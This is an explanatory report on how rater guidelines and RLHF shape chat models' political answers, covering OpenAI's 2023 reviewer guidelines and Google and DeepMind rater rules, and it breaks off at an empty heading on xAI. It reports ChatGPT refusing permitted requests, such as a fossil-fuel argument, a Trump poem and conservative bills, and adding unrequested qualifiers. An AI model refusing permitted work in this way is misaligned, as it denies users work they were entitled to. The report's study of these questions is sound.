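# Political neutrality instructions for AI raters and the measured political lean of chat models

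## How human ratings shape a chat model's political answers

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which a company first trains on a large amount of text and then adjusts until it behaves like an assistant. Much of the adjustment depends on people the company pays to compare, score or write answers. Companies call these people reviewers, labelers, annotators or tutors; this report calls them all *raters*. Raters work from rater guidelines, the developer's written rules for which answers to prefer.

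Answers to political questions are hard to rate because the public disagrees about what a good answer is. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in February 2023 that it instructs raters in its guidelines not to favour any political group. Researchers who test chat models have nonetheless continued to report a political lean, meaning that the answers systematically favour one side, usually the left. How both can be true depends on the steps between a rater's choice and the answer a user sees, and on how the researchers define a lean.

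### The stages of training

A chat model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The training procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve later predictions. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A model trained on billions of sentences learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, along with some of the biases in those sentences.

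This stage produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. Lists of quiz questions follow this pattern. The internet also contains court rulings, sermons, campaign leaflets and comment threads about abortion, and a base model can continue any of them in the same style. It has no consistent way of giving its own answer, though its continuations may still lean one way if its training text did.

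The next stage is training on demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early account, describing how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them, using only about 13,000 prompts. Timoneda cites later work in which 1,000 examples were enough for a model to follow instructions it had not seen in training. Asked for the capital of France, the model now answers "Paris", a fact it had already learned from text. The demonstrations mostly teach it a manner of answering, and on political prompts it learns that manner from sentences a rater wrote.

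Writing answers is slow, so most of the human effort goes into judging them. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that resemble those raters preferred. In the last stage, the chat model answered a further 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without human raters. An algorithm then adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure, from the comparisons onward, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

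Since 2022, developers have also started using language models for some of the judging, because they cost less and scale better than human raters (Coyne, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). This reduces the number of human choices in the process, but someone still has to write the rules that tell the model grader what a good political answer is. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a related method, which rewards Claude for answers that come closer to a list of written character traits. One of those traits mentions abortion and gun control by name and commits the model to discussing different perspectives without taking sides.

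### Why guidelines stay general

OpenAI said its guidelines outline a few categories because nobody can write a rule for every question users will ask. Raters apply the guidelines to a range of example prompts, and the model generalises from their ratings to other prompts. Some of the guidance covered a specific kind of output, such as responses to requests for illegal content. Other guidance was much broader, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

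Raters may see few political prompts. Of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, raters marked 7.7 percent as asking for opinionated content and 1.1 percent as asking for a moral judgement. Opinionated content covers far more than politics, so any one political controversy probably appeared only a handful of times, if at all. The model had to generalise to controversies that did not appear.

Coyne calls one role raters can play *extension*, in which they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. InstructGPT fits this description well. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants for the rating work whose rankings and flags of sensitive text agreed with their own, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent.

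Raters can extend the designers' preferences to new cases only as far as they can tell what the designers would want. Coyne objects that a rater told by the InstructGPT instructions to check whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot know whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the community's or her own. The raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers gave most comparisons to only one rater.

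A chat model can also apply a rule learned from ratings too broadly. The InstructGPT raters were told to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty. When someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was partly to blame, but they did not test this and called for more study of how different instructions change a model's behaviour. Similarly, if raters sensibly reward neutrality on contested political questions, a model may also stay neutral on questions that have a fairly clear answer.

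### One question, from prompt to tuned behaviour

A model might produce two candidate answers to the prompt "Should abortion be legal?" The first says that abortion should be legal because a woman has the right to decide about her own body. The second explains, without taking a position, that supporters of legal abortion appeal to bodily autonomy, that opponents appeal to the moral status of the fetus, and that the law differs from place to place.

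A rater who compares two answers about abortion under a guideline on controversial topics must first decide whether the topic is controversial. This is easy for abortion but would be harder for, say, vaccination. She then picks an answer, and the training data record the prompt, both answers and her choice, but not her reason. InstructGPT's raters could tick a box for "expresses opinion", but the reward model learned only from their choices.

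A single rating has little effect, but after thousands of ratings that favor balanced answers, the reward model scores answers that lay out both sides above answers that pick one. During tuning, the chat model gets a low score whenever it takes a side on a similar political question, and the resulting adjustments make it do so less often. It then also lays out both sides on questions no rater saw, such as a local dispute over gun permits.

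The guideline about positions does not settle every pair. Both answers may describe both camps without taking a position, but one gives supporters three sentences and opponents one, or one writes "unborn child" where the other writes "fetus". The rater then picks the answer that reads better to her, and her choice enters the data in the same form as a choice decided by the guideline. Timoneda makes the general point that raters apply a developer's rules together with their own judgement. If many raters' judgement leaned the same way on pairs like this, the reward model would learn that lean as readily as it learns the rule. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

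Current systems differ considerably in how they handle abortion. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with assistants from six developers, in which the simulated user first mentioned a political identity in passing and later asked for a view. He counted an answer that takes no position as a refusal, so the answer the rater preferred above would count as a refusal. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT engaged with every user and mirrored the user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and to almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability.

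These results do not isolate the effect of raters, because developers also add a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation starts), classifiers that block some requests, and filters that alter answers before the user sees them. Developers disclose only part of this, and Timoneda warns that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

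### What "politically biased" can mean

People who call a model biased may mean different things. The most obvious kind of bias is stating an opinion, such as that abortion should or should not be legal. A model can also treat two sides unequally without giving a view. Asked for an essay in favour of legal abortion and another against it, it might write three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. It can also describe the facts in one side's terms, so that a reader takes in a point of view along with the information.

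Developers and researchers define political bias in similar ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades answers on five axes: "personal political expression", "asymmetric coverage", political refusals, language that dismisses the user's view, and language that inflames it. It adds that bias may appear as one-sided framing even when each fact is correct. Anthropic tests for unequal treatment with paired prompts, which make requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, and compares how well the model responds to each. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, defines framing bias as the use of loaded rather than neutral language.

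The distinctions matter because a model can do well on one count and badly on another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on opposed political requests, once for whether they help both sides equally and once for whether the sentiment of the answers stays consistent:

| Model | Consistency of help | Consistency of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 42.6% |
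| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.4% | 48.6% |

Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the four models, has the lowest score for help and the highest for sentiment. Sentiment is not quite the same as framing, but the gap is wide enough that a single "bias score" would hide most of the difference. This also matters for raters, because an instruction not to take a position directly covers stated opinions, but covers unequal effort and loaded wording only if raters interpret it broadly or other parts of the guidelines address them.

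### Left of what?

Political lean is measured relative to a reference point, such as the middle of a country's politics. An answer in favour of high taxes and generous welfare is further from the middle of American politics than from the middle of Swedish politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the parties and issues of the 2026 Swedish election and compared the results with a similar American study, in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. The paper concludes from this comparison that political context affects the result.

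Researchers measure a model's political lean in several ways. Many give the model a political questionnaire and measure how far its score is from the questionnaire's zero point, or compare its answers with an opinion poll. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) uses the votes of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on more than 15,000 motions. The choice of measure affects the finding. Timoneda cites one study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referenda.

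Having a midpoint does not make any of these measures neutral. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that nobody has argued that neutrality means scoring zero on a political test or matching average public opinion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the moderate view between left and right is also a political position, and that staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

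Stray and colleagues propose asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of each answer. They discard an answer if another would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Of the remaining answers, they call neutral the one with the most nearly equal approval from the two sides. One advantage of this definition is that anyone can test it with a survey. It is still a choice of reference point, though, because it assumes that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust. A critic who cares more about accuracy could reasonably reject it.

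Studies using different measures mostly find that chat models lean left. When Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok's did not. Chen found models left-leaning or centrist, with a clear negative bias towards right-conservative parties. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier work as consistently placing most leading models left of centre, with mixed evidence on Grok. However, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal shares of left, centre and right-leaning news articles and found right-leaning content over-represented in most of the summaries. Summarising supplied articles is a different task from answering a question, so this result does not overturn the other findings, but it does show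 that chat models don't lean left in every task.

Developers tell raters not to take sides, but most studies still find a political lean in chat models. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in 2023, when it called any biases that emerge from the process "bugs, not features". The lean may come from the text the model was first trained on. Raters may introduce it through choices that the guidelines don't settle, or the instruction to be balanced may itself favour one side when people apply it. Part of the measured lean may also come from the test used to measure it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each needs a different fix. Rewriting the guidelines would not change the text the base model learned from, and retraining the model would not correct a test with a badly chosen neutral point.

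## The reviewer guidelines OpenAI published in February 2023

On 16 February 2023, after two months of complaints that ChatGPT favoured the left, OpenAI published three pages of the instructions it gave ChatGPT's raters, whom it called reviewers. The pages cover political and controversial topics, and outsiders could use them to compare OpenAI's written rules with the answers users were getting. One of the complaints was about a request that also appears in the rules as a worked example.

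### The complaints about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 16 December, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, tweeted that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and called the danger "deadly". He was replying to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had complained about users coaxing racist and sexist answers out of the company's tools and then taking offence at them (Fortune, 2023).

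Critics disagreed about the cause from the start. Brian Chau, writing in UnHerd (2022), quoted the researcher David Rozado's guess that ChatGPT had learned its bias from internet text with too many establishment sources. Chau thought this explained only part of the problem and also blamed OpenAI's content filter. The filter is a separate program that compares a text with examples people have labelled as hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm, scores it from 0 to 1, and counts a score above a threshold as a violation. Chau argued that OpenAI defined hate so broadly that the filter would probably flag true statements about differences between groups. He did not show that the filter had produced the answers he objected to. He found no sign that its designers were partisans and attributed their choices to discrimination law.

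The label "woke" spread as a description of ChatGPT after an article in the conservative magazine National Review, according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a USA Today report. Conservatives began testing ChatGPT and posting the results. In one widely shared answer, ChatGPT refused to use a racial slur even to prevent an imaginary nuclear disaster. Futurism defended some of the refusals that National Review had criticised, arguing that the divisive political stories ChatGPT declined to write had done real damage to democracy.

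The Washington Times (2023) went further than single screenshots. In the week of OpenAI's announcement it reported a set of requests from both political sides:

| Request from the left | Response | Request from the right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to defund Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Wrote it | Bill to fund a border wall | Balked at first |
| Bill to ban assault-style rifles | Wrote it | Bill for a moment of silence in public schools | Refused, citing the Constitution |
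| Bill to protect abortion rights throughout pregnancy | Wrote it | Bill to bar abortion unless the mother's life is at risk | Balked, citing the Constitution |
| President Trump's top "whoppers" | Gave three | President Biden's top "whoppers" | Refused |

All four differences are in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, the newspaper did not report how often it repeated each request, and some of the paired requests differ in more than their politics. For example, a moment of silence raises questions about religion in schools that a rifle ban doesn't. The objection to the abortion bill may have been out of date rather than partisan. ChatGPT had learned mostly from text written before June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. Under the earlier rulings, such a bill would have been unconstitutional.

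### The Trump and Biden poems

The best-known example was a tweet of 1 February, viewed 29 million times, which showed that ChatGPT would not write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but would write one about Joe Biden, then president. In the refusal, ChatGPT said it was not programmed to produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". Its poem for Biden described "a leader with a heart so true". Musk called the difference a serious concern. Altman tweeted the same day that OpenAI was working to make the default settings more neutral and to let users adjust the system within broad bounds, which he said was "harder than it sounds".

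People who worked at OpenAI told Semafor that they could not explain the refusal either (*ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*, 2023). Since the launch, researchers there had noticed ChatGPT refusing requests it should have answered. Semafor was also told that OpenAI had never written a rule or done any training specifically to stop ChatGPT from discussing Trump.

The reporter suggested an indirect cause. Raters would have marked down incendiary answers on any subject, and the internet holds a great deal of abusive text about Trump. A reward model learns only from which answers raters preferred. If answers that mention Trump are often rated lower because they are abusive, the reward model can learn to give low scores to his name as well as to the abuse. A refusal would then score higher than even a polite poem about him, and tuning would make the refusal more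 likely. This could happen even if no rater ever saw a request for a poem about Trump.

This could happen under RLHF, but the evidence that it did is thin. Semafor's sources were anonymous and had an interest in the answer, and the explanation was the reporter's guess. That guess also doesn't fit the Washington Times results well. If Trump's name alone set off refusals, ChatGPT should have declined to list his "whoppers" too, but it listed three. Perhaps the model had learned a narrower rule, such as not to praise him. Or the poem results may have been partly chance, since ChatGPT can answer the same request differently each time.

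Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator whom Semafor quoted, suspected that engineers had "hard coded" the disclaimers. If so, OpenAI could quickly delete the rule, but if the reporter's explanation was right and the model had picked up the habit from ratings on other subjects, OpenAI would have to collect new ratings and train the model again.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI titled the document *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* and dated it July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. SiliconANGLE described it as a three-page overview of policy on controversial topics, with some information on internal workflow (*OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue*). OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022 with what it had learned from the launch, according to Kopytoff (2023, *'I can't answer that'*), who did not report which lines were new.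 The Verge reprinted the main clauses (*As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules for answering culture war queries*).

These pages are only a portion of the guidelines. OpenAI also held weekly meetings with raters to answer their questions and clarify the guidance, but it did not publish what it told them. The published clauses show what raters had in writing on politics, and how much they had to settle themselves or in those meetings.

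A rater first had to decide which part of the document a request fell under. One part lists inappropriate content, including hate speech, harassment, the glorification of violence and sexual material. ChatGPT should answer requests for such content with something like "I can't answer that". Another part covers "culture war" topics, which ChatGPT should normally discuss. Kopytoff lists abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights among the examples, along with conflicts over values, morality and lifestyle.

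Which of the two parts applies can determine whether ChatGPT answers a request. A request for a joke about transgender activists might count as harassment, which ChatGPT should decline, or as a culture-war topic, which it should engage with. Other subjects fit neither part well. A dispute over income tax, for example, is clearly political, but few people would call it a conflict over lifestyle.

### Describing views and breaking up questions

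OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to respond to controversial topics by offering to describe some viewpoints of people and movements. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying ChatGPT should do this instead of trying to "take the correct viewpoint on these complex topics".

The instruction leaves the rater to decide which viewpoints an answer should include. A model asked whether transgender women should compete in women's sport could describe the views of transgender athletes, their competitors, sports federations, religious conservatives, or feminists (who disagree among themselves). An answer with any two or three of these would comply. The rater has to decide which omissions matter, how large a movement must be to deserve a mention, and whether the answer describes each group in words its members would accept.

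She also has to decide how much of the topic is a matter of viewpoint. Whether sport should put fairness or inclusion first is a question of values, but researchers can measure how much hormone treatment reduces an athlete's strength. The Verge raised the same difficulty about climate change, which scientists agree humans are causing but many right-wing outlets attribute to natural cycles. A rater who treats the cause of warming as controversial would reward an answer that presents both claims side by side. Another rater following the same clause could mark that answer down because she considers only the policy response controversial.

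OpenAI also told raters that ChatGPT should, where possible, break complicated and politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones. For example, the model could turn "Why does the government let immigrants take our jobs?" into questions about how many immigrants have work permits, what economists have found about wages, and which industries rely on foreign labour. Each has a factual answer, but the rater has to judge whether the set is fair. If the questions cover the benefits to employers but omit the wages of the least educated workers, the answer can be accurate in every sentence and still present only one side's case. The rater must also judge whether the user wanted facts at all, since a person who asks whether abortion is murder may already know the medical facts.

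The clause could have helped with the "whoppers" request. ChatGPT could have replaced the loaded word and listed statements by both Trump and Biden that fact-checkers had rated false. Instead, it accepted the word for one president but objected for the other that nobody should use it without considering the context.

### Writing arguments on request

Under the most permissive clause, ChatGPT should generally comply with requests to "write an argument for X" unless they are inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined "inflammatory" narrowly, as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. Without that definition, the exception could cover most of American politics, since arguments on either side of an issue like abortion anger many people.

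This threshold is high, and it allows far more than ChatGPT's critics were getting from the model. An argument for a border wall or against affirmative action falls well below it.

The definition is still hard to apply to history. Communist governments killed millions of people, and so did colonial ones. A rater would have to decide whether an essay in favour of communism promotes an idea that led to massive loss of life, or whether the blame for the deaths lies with particular regimes that held it. The same goes for an essay defending the invasion of Iraq or the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Raters with different politics would probably draw up different lists of deadly ideas, and nearly everybody agrees on the three examples OpenAI gave.

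Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should not argue for the worst ideas in its own voice, but it may describe the arguments that historical people and movements made for them. A history student can therefore ask how slaveholders defended slavery. The rater must decide how much attribution is enough. An answer might open with "Defenders of slavery claimed that" and then present their case for six fluent paragraphs without attributing it again. It describes a historical argument, but someone could cut the first five words and post the rest as a defense of slavery.

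The clause mentions only arguments, while many of the disputed requests were for poems, jokes, stories and bills. Applying it to a poem of praise seems reasonable, because the user is again asking for one side of a case, but each rater had to decide that for herself.

### Sides, groups and the political process

After listing what ChatGPT should do, the guidelines prohibit it from affiliating with one side or the other, such as a political party, and from judging one group as good or bad.

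A rater can easily apply the ban on affiliation to an answer that says "I support the Democrats". The ban is harder to apply when a model's answers never mention a party but agree with the Democrats on guns, abortion and immigration, because a rater sees one answer at a time, on one topic, and cannot see the pattern.

The ban on judging groups depends on what counts as a group. As written, it makes no exception for the Ku Klux Klan, though raters presumably would not have wanted ChatGPT to stay neutral about it. It is also unclear whether a single politician counts as a group, or whether criticism of a party's record counts as judging the party. Neither prohibition covers ChatGPT's answer that using a racial slur is "never morally permissible", because that is a judgement about an act.

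OpenAI's list of inappropriate content includes "content attempting to influence the political process", alongside hate speech and sexual material. This ban is the one most likely to conflict with the rest of the document, because most political argument is an attempt to influence the political process. A strict rater could apply it to a letter to a senator, an opinion piece on energy policy or a speech for a school board meeting, and could have rejected all six of the Washington Times's bills. Under that reading, little would remain of the instruction to write arguments on request. A lenient rater would apply the ban only to election leaflets and fabricated stories about candidates.

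In March 2023, OpenAI adopted a narrower rule for its users. It banned the use of ChatGPT for political campaigning, including producing campaign material in high volumes, but exempted grassroots advocacy. ChatGPT did not reliably follow this rule either. Engadget reported in *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* that the Washington Post had little trouble getting ChatGPT to break it.

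Under these clauses, a careful rater could have defended either writing the Trump poem or refusing to write it. If she treated the poem as a kind of argument, she would prefer that ChatGPT write it. If she thought that praise in ChatGPT's own voice amounted to affiliation, or that a poem about a politician might influence the political process, she would prefer the refusal. The actual refusal objected to "political" content, which resembles the concern about influencing the political process. But all three readings apply equally to Biden, so the clauses alone cannot explain why ChatGPT wrote a poem about him and not about Trump.

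The way raters worked made such differences hard to catch. In the method OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, a rater ranked several answers to the same prompt, so one rater might compare responses to the Trump request while another compared responses to the Biden request. Each could make a defensible choice, but together their choices would teach the model to favour Biden. OpenAI told raters not to favour any political group, but this kind of favouritism is visible only when someone looks at the two requests side by side, and the published clauses contain no instruction to do that.

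### The fossil-fuel example

OpenAI gave one example for the clause on arguments, in which a user had asked for "an argument for using more fossil fuels" and ChatGPT was supposed to comply "without qualifiers". This is the most concrete line in the excerpt and the easiest to check, because several people had made almost the same request.

Alex Epstein, who wrote a book in favour of fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument for using more of them to increase human happiness. On 23 December 2022 he complained that ChatGPT now prohibited such arguments, although it used to offer them. A blogger at Chicago Boyz tried the same prompt a couple of days later and got "a pretty decent essay", as he put it in *New Frontiers in Censorship and Propaganda*. When he tried again after the new year, ChatGPT refused, saying that the argument went against scientific consensus and the principles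 of sustainability (*ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*).

Fox News had a similar experience. In December 2022, ChatGPT listed ten benefits of fossil fuels for its reporters. When they asked again in early 2023, ChatGPT declined and recommended solar, wind and hydropower instead. Fox presented this as a change in ChatGPT's position. The Chicago Boyz results suggest instead that ChatGPT could either answer or refuse the same prompt within days, though OpenAI may also have changed the model in between.

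The refusals conflict with the written rule. None of the published clauses tells raters to protect sustainability, and the clause on arguments supports writing the argument. The reason ChatGPT gave must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from its original training text, from raters who thought such an argument harmful, or from an unpublished part of the guidelines. A rater who counted the deaths caused by air pollution and climate change might have placed fossil fuels among the ideas that led to massive loss of life. The fossil fuel example rules out that reading, which may be why OpenAI included it.

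The date OpenAI wrote the line therefore matters, and there are signs that it was in December. The phrase in the guidelines, "argument for using more fossil fuels", appears word for word in Epstein's prompt. OpenAI also refers to a user's request in the past tense, and ChatGPT had no public users in July 2022. Neither sign is conclusive. Customers had been sending requests to OpenAI's earlier models for years, and Kopytoff places the update "shortly after" the launch, which could mean before Epstein's complaint. OpenAI has not said which lines it added.

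Either date is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT simply followed its guidelines. If the example was already there in July, OpenAI released a model that sometimes broke an explicit instruction. If OpenAI added it in December, the refusals of early 2023 show how slowly a new rule takes effect, because raters have to apply it to new answers and OpenAI has to train on their choices before users see any difference.

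On 17 February, the day after publication, the blogger Tim Boucher tested the guidelines' fossil fuel example on ChatGPT. Boucher (2023) reports that it supplied arguments for fossil fuels, but opened by saying it could not take a position on a controversial issue. It closed by warning about pollution, climate change and health, and advising the user to look for sustainable alternatives. Boucher considered these statements qualifiers.

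The answer ChatGPT gave him seems to mix two instructions. The opening disclaimer follows the rule about not taking sides, even though the user had asked for an argument, not ChatGPT's opinion. A rater would have to know which instruction takes priority here and decide what counts as a qualifier. The December answer that satisfied Fox also contained a qualifier, granting that it is important to consider the harm fossil fuels do to the environment, but a good advocate often concedes a point like that in order to answer it.

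OpenAI's example avoids the hardest cases, because someone can argue for more fossil fuels on the basis of price and reliability without stating anything false. An argument that vaccines cause autism is not a call for mass killing, but it cannot be made honestly. The reprinted clauses do not specify whether ChatGPT should write that argument without qualifiers too.

### "Bugs, not features"

In the post accompanying the guidelines, OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid, but it called any biases that emerged from training "bugs, not features".

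This was OpenAI's answer to the charge of deliberate bias, and the excerpt partly supports that answer. Nothing in the published clauses favours the left, and in the one politically charged example, ChatGPT is supposed to write an argument that conservatives wanted. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word about the unpublished parts.

A political lean can also be a side effect of a rule that OpenAI wrote on purpose. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that ChatGPT's training led it to avoid political topics and to take care over marginalised groups. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that no AI system can be perfectly neutral but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected". AI companies have good reason to penalise hateful text heavily after Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs on Twitter in 2016. If raters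 see hostility more readily in conservative requests about race or gender than in liberal ones, the model will refuse more of the conservative requests. OpenAI would have intended the rule but not this result, so neither "bug" nor "feature" quite describes the lean.

OpenAI promised to give raters clearer instructions on the pitfalls of bias and on controversial figures and themes. It also said it was working to publish aggregated demographic information about raters, because who they are is "an additional source of potential bias". The mention of controversial figures suggests that raters had little guidance about people such as Trump, which is consistent with what Semafor's sources said.

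Boucher wanted to see methods rather than intentions, and asked why OpenAI had published a document from before ChatGPT's release if it had a newer version. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would refine the guidelines and share them, but was wary of users "gaming" the system. For instance, a user who knows that ChatGPT will describe the arguments of historical movements could phrase a request for propaganda as a request for such a description.

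OpenAI does not seem to have published the demographic data on its raters. The data would have been of limited use without a question about politics, since age, sex and nationality only weakly predict how a person would rate an answer about gun control. Outsiders cannot tell whether raters received clearer instructions in private. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the nearest public successor to the guidelines, its first Model Spec, a general statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote there that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how to approach controversial topics.

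OpenAI placed more hope in customisation. It announced an upgrade that would let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour, even to produce answers that OpenAI strongly disagreed with. It hoped to set the limits partly through public consultation. Altman had said in January that a user should be able to write down a few pages of values and have the system follow them, "because it should be your AI". This would let a conservative and a liberal each have an assistant they trusted. OpenAI acknowledged the risk that such assistants might "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Customisation would not have removed the need for rater guidelines, since many users never change a default setting and somebody still has to decide how ChatGPT answers them.

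## What xAI, Apple and DeepMind told their raters

Google and DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, printed their rater rules on politics in the appendices of research papers in 2022, before OpenAI's guidelines became public. xAI's and Apple's rules became public in 2025 because journalists obtained internal documents. OpenAI had largely left its raters to decide which political questions have a right answer and which call for neutrality. The other developers handled that decision in different ways.

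### Google's LaMDA

Google described its LaMDA chat models in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists three objectives that raters used to judge whether an answer was safe. The first is to avoid content that could cause harm, such as instructions for violence, and the second is to avoid unjust treatment of people, such as slurs. The third, which covers politics, is to avoid harmful misinformation and "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement".

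This objective separated facts from opinions more clearly than OpenAI's later clauses did. It counted answers that contradicted well-established expert consensus as unsafe, so an answer that blamed global warming on natural cycles would fail. Under OpenAI's clauses, the rater decided whether such an answer was acceptable.

Google's rule on opinions covered anything a reader could take as "a position for or against any candidate or political party", except widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This was broad enough that a suspicious rater could interpret praise for public health insurance as support for the Democrats.

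Google asked people to start conversations with LaMDA about a "sensitive" topic and let them decide what was sensitive, so a controversy that none of them thought of had little chance of entering the data. Some of these people were Google employees and others were crowdworkers. In the larger of the two groups Google surveyed, 91 percent had a college or graduate degree.

Three American crowdworkers then judged each of LaMDA's answers. Of the 48,348 answers in the data, 1,260 (2.6 percent) were labeled as misinformation, the label that seems to cover the third objective. Divisive opinions can make up only part of that group. Google used the labels to train a classifier that discards unsafe answers before the user sees them.

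Some opinions still passed the classifier. When someone asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the untuned model replied "Of course", but added that it could understand why the answer was no. The tuned LaMDA replied that they should, with the same federal rights as other married couples. Thoppilan and colleagues printed both answers to illustrate the effects of safety tuning, but the tuned answer takes a side more firmly.

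A rater could defend the tuned answer under the exception for human rights, although many countries do not recognise a right to same-sex marriage. Alternatively, the raters may have agreed with answers like this one and not seen them as divisive. A single example, which the researchers selected, is not enough to show which explanation is right.

Google's other instructions may also have favoured opinions. A separate group of raters judged whether answers were interesting, and Google told them to reward answers that were "insightful, unexpected, or witty" and mark down monotonous and predictable ones. LaMDA wrote several candidate answers, removed the unsafe ones and ranked the rest by quality. An even-handed summary of the abortion debate is safe but fairly predictable, so a livelier answer with a point of view could rank above it if both passed the safety classifier.

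### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind took a more detailed approach in September 2022 with Sparrow, a research model that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) used 23 short rules instead of asking raters whether an answer was safe in general. A rater received one rule at a time, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then scored the conversation on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

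The researchers trained a model on these scores to predict whether an answer broke a given rule. During tuning, Sparrow's reward for an answer mainly combined how much raters would probably like it with its average score on the rules. A rule could therefore affect Sparrow's behaviour even when raters would not have thought of it while choosing their preferred answer.

None of DeepMind's 23 rules mentions politics. The closest is "Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". DeepMind adopted it because people who mistake a program for a person may rely on it too much, a concern that has little to do with neutrality. The rule prohibits "I think abortion should be legal" but not a one-sided essay on abortion in the third person. A rater could object to such an essay only under another rule, such as the catch-all against harmful statements.

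Sparrow could still pass judgement on a political dispute without claiming an opinion, as it did in one conversation. A user asked about the historical arguments against giving women the vote, and then whether they were good arguments. Sparrow answered "Not really" and explained that most of them relied on stereotypes that had been proven false. Few readers today would object to that judgement.

Sparrow broke the rule on opinions more often than any other rule, in 41 percent of 4,302 ratings. In one conversation, a user asked about the death penalty and Sparrow replied, "I don't think there should be any punishment". The figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because most of the ratings come from conversations in which people were trying to make Sparrow fail. It is also a poor guide to political opinions, since a claim to enjoy music breaks the same rule.

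Sparrow nevertheless told users that it had been trained "not to have opinions on political, social, or religious issues". The wording comes from a sample exchange in the prompt DeepMind placed before each conversation, in which a user asks whether Biden is a better president than "the last guy" and Sparrow declines to answer. Sparrow also gave this disclaimer where it made no sense, to one person who had been sad for weeks and wondered about depression, and to another with a sore eye.

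The developers had scripted the disclaimer, but a user could easily have mistaken it for a description of what DeepMind told its raters. A chat model's account of its own training is therefore weak evidence about rater guidelines. For later commercial models, leaked documents have provided better evidence.

DeepMind recruited its raters in the United Kingdom and required them to have an undergraduate degree. Its demographic tables cover age, gender, ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and education, but not political views. Google's tables for LaMDA also omit political views.

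### xAI's instructions to its tutors

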